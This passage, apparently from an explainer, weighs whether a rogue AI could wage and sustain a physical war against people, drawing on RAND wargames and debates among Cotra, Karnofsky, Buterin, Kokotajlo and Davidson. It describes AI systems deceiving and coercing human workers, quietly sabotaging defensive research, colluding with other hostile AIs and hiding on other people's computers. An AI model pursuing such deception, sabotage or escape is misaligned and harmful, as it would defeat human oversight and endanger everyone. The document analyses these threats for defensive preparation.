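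Workers can refuse or sabotage the work, and redesigning the machines gives them many opportunities. A technician can report that a bad part passed its test, and a pilot can blame the weather for a failure that a jammer caused. If a fix passes through 20 people and each has a 5% chance of spoiling it unnoticed, it has only about a 36% chance of coming through intact. The AI could reduce the danger by watching workers through cameras and by giving the same job to several teams and comparing the results, but that would take more people and more time.

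Workers who don't know who they are working for have no reason to refuse. Deception would work best before the fighting starts, when a factory making drone motors looks like any other factory. Once the AI was openly at war, it would have to rely more on threats, money or control of a government. Cotra and Lee discussed an arrangement in which people with no special skills wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but hoped people would not put up with it.

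The number of workers an AI needs also matters. Cotra argues that if it needed only hundreds or thousands, defectors or coerced workers might be enough. Controlling tens of millions without a state would be much harder. The premise that an AI would have no people to do the work is therefore weak if the AI acts through a government, but more plausible if it has to recruit in secret, at least while robots are as limited as they are in 2026.

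### Defenders who depend on the same AI

People could keep adapting only if they still had working communications, factories and AI tools. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four exercises at RAND that tested this. Current and former American officials and analysts played the president's national security advisers after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents had launched the attack on their own, spread around the world and were taking over factories.

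The players had trouble diagnosing the attack, which mattered because they wanted to confront China if it was responsible but needed its help if the attacker was a rogue AI. They also found that the government had little ability to shut down selected systems, and asked for secure communications and backups for critical infrastructure. Many thought an effective response to the AI might be almost impossible. RAND's researchers wrote the scenario and decided how far the agents had spread, so the exercises are better evidence of gaps in preparation than of how such a conflict would end.

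An AI might also take over machines that people had built for other purposes. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary, which might exploit a flaw common to many of them. If robots had taken over most repair work, few people might know how to restore infrastructure damaged in an attack. An attacker that relied on these robots could also be vulnerable, since defenders who found a common flaw could use it to disable them. Vermeer and colleagues recommend favoring robots built for one kind of job. That would also make it harder for an AI to use a captured fleet for repairs and redesign.

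Buterin thinks defenders have better prospects because their technology would improve too. He criticizes *AI 2027* for giving the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's abilities stay about the same. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can help people install sensors and filters in their buildings. He sets three conditions for this kind of defense. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security, including defenses against drones. The hostile AI must be unable to hack all of those defenses at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

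Of the named writers, Buterin comes closest to the premise that defenders would keep adapting. But he says little about drones, except that it is fairly clear how to defend against even mosquito-sized ones by similar means. He doesn't discuss how long each new defense would work or who would redesign it.

Several researchers answered Buterin in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. Abram Demski pointed out that in *AI 2027* AI systems would also develop the defensive technology, and the best of those systems are allied against people. Those systems could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo thought they could do this without arousing suspicion by working visibly on many defensive projects and neglecting the few that mattered. Tom Davidson was more hopeful, suggesting that human experts could make their own list of the 50 most promising defenses and check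 whether the AI had left out any good ones.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much of a lead the hostile AI would need. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AI systems six months behind would lose. Davidson replied that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a six-month delay seemed fine. The airframe example supports Davidson on this point. If the defenders' AI took three times as long on design as the attacker's, design would take 12 days instead of four, and the whole process would take 147 days instead of 139. But Kokotajlo also worried that the stronger AI might think of an attack the defenders had not considered, or sabotage their work, and faster factories would not solve either problem.

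Defenders can also fail to act on warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Ukraine had months of warning about jet-powered drones but was not yet mass-producing fast interceptors when the drones arrived.

If defenders have AI they can trust, they may have an advantage over an AI working alone. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation. At "adequacy," machines can barely produce something in a field without people. At "parity," removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. At "supremacy," the work would go better without people, as in chess. Cotra thinks every major economic sector is still below adequacy, so its output would fall to zero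 if people stopped working.

This implies that until AI reaches supremacy, a team of people and AI should redesign weapons better than an equally capable AI alone. An AI adversary could still win before then if it had more factories or a head start. Cotra expects that once AI reaches supremacy in making its own chips, power plants and robots, every country will depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Human adaptation would not help much then.

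### What happens if the campaign stalls

The AI might survive a stalled campaign. Karnofsky imagines an "AI headquarters" where it can safely run servers and factories. The headquarters might have enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AI could also divide itself among several sites, some hidden on other people's computers. Drones that could no longer conquer new territory might still be able to defend a few buildings.

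Karnofsky also thinks that spreading AI across many companies and governments would offer people little protection if those systems worked together toward goals that people did not share. Lukas Finnveden similarly suggested, in reply to Buterin, that several hostile AI systems might cooperate against people and divide the gains. That would give an attacker the factories of several companies and leave the defenders with fewer AI systems to help them catch up.

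A stall could favor either side. Defenders who knew where the AI was could use the time to cut it off from electricity and spare parts, while the AI could build better robots and gradually replace its human workers. Cotra wants researchers to map every job involved in keeping AI running and to track how many people it still needs. To estimate how long a stall might last, armies would need a similar count of the people who redesign their weapons, which neither Russia nor Ukraine has published.
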